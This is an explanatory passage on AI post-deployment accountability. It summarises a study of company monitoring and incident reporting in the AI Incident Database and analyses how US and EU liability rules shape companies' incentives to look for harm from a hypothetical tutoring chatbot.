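In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) tried to measure how often companies did what such rules require. They selected 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 out of the 1,365 in the AI Incident Database, leaving out deliberate misuse, scams and misinformation. They used software to search the reports for words suggesting that a company had monitored its product, reported the incident or taken other steps. They compared the results with the AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary American framework for managing AI risk.

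| Step | What the reports showed |
|---|---|
| Monitoring after release | No evidence in 77.1% of incidents |
| Formal report of a serious incident | No evidence in 82.9% of the incidents to which the duty would apply |
| Recall, suspension or removal | Some evidence in 57.5% |
| Data protection impact assessment | Some evidence in 0.4% |

These figures do not show that most of the companies broke the law. The AI Act's monitoring and reporting articles did not apply to anyone before August 2026, and many incidents happened outside the EU. News reports also seldom mention a company's internal paperwork. Of the 219 incidents to which the data protection law applied, the researchers could not judge 92.2%. The figures are more useful for comparing monitoring with removal. Companies often pulled a product after harm became public, but the reports rarely showed that they had been monitoring for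 it.

Companies discovered only 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring. They at least partly met the AI Act's monitoring requirement in 87.5% of those cases, compared with 5.3% of the cases that outsiders discovered. Mumtaz and colleagues call internal monitoring a strong indicator of compliance, but warn that the group is small and that better-run companies may be more likely to monitor. Some of the difference also follows from their definition, because their test for whether a company had monitored its product included how the incident came to light.

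### Does liability make companies look for harm?

Supporters of liability argue that a company that must pay for injuries will look for them early, while they are still few and cheap to prevent. Critics reply that the company may avoid looking because its findings, like a harm list, could be used against it in court. Both effects are real, and either could outweigh the other.

Suppose a fault in the tutoring chatbot would injure 100 pupils if the company did not monitor for it. Only 10% of them could trace the injury to the chatbot and win $1 million each, so the company would expect to pay $10 million. With good monitoring, the company would correct the fault after 20 injuries, but its records would help 60% of those pupils win. The company would then expect to pay $12 million plus the cost of monitoring, even though 80 fewer pupils would be injured.

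If more than 12% of the pupils could win their claims without the company's records, the company would pay less in compensation by monitoring for harm. The law can encourage monitoring by making ignorance a poor defence. American negligence law does this to some extent, since it covers dangers that a company should have known about. The EU directive goes further because injured people need not prove carelessness. A manufacturer can escape liability for a defect that no one could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but not for one that it failed to look for.

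Under some rules, a company is still better off not knowing about harm. American juries can add punitive damages when a company consciously disregarded a danger, which is easier to prove if it has internal warnings on file. European courts can presume a defect when a company withholds evidence, but a company that never collected any has nothing to withhold. A separate duty to monitor, like Article 72 of the EU AI Act, closes that gap because failing to collect the records is itself a breach.

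The law also protects corrections unevenly. In American federal courts, an injured person generally cannot use a later repair to prove that the product was defective. California's courts do not apply their version of this rule to strict product liability claims, and many of the suits against AI companies are in California. A company there might worry that repairing a chatbot would look like an admission, but leaving the fault in place would expose the company to new claims from anyone injured afterwards.

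There is little direct evidence of how AI companies respond to these incentives. OpenAI published its estimates of distress among ChatGPT users two months after the Raine family sued, which fits the supporters' view, but journalists and regulators were also pressing the company. The small share of incidents that companies found themselves fits the critics' view, though public databases may miss incidents that companies find and fix quietly.

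Liability is likely to encourage monitoring when injured people have other ways to prove their case, and to discourage it when the company's own records are the only proof. The tutoring company has 2 million users, so it has to expect that parents, teachers and journalists will eventually notice serious harm. Its harm list includes emotional dependence and a way to measure it, so if the company stopped counting those long evening conversations, a jury could conclude that it had chosen not to know about the harm.
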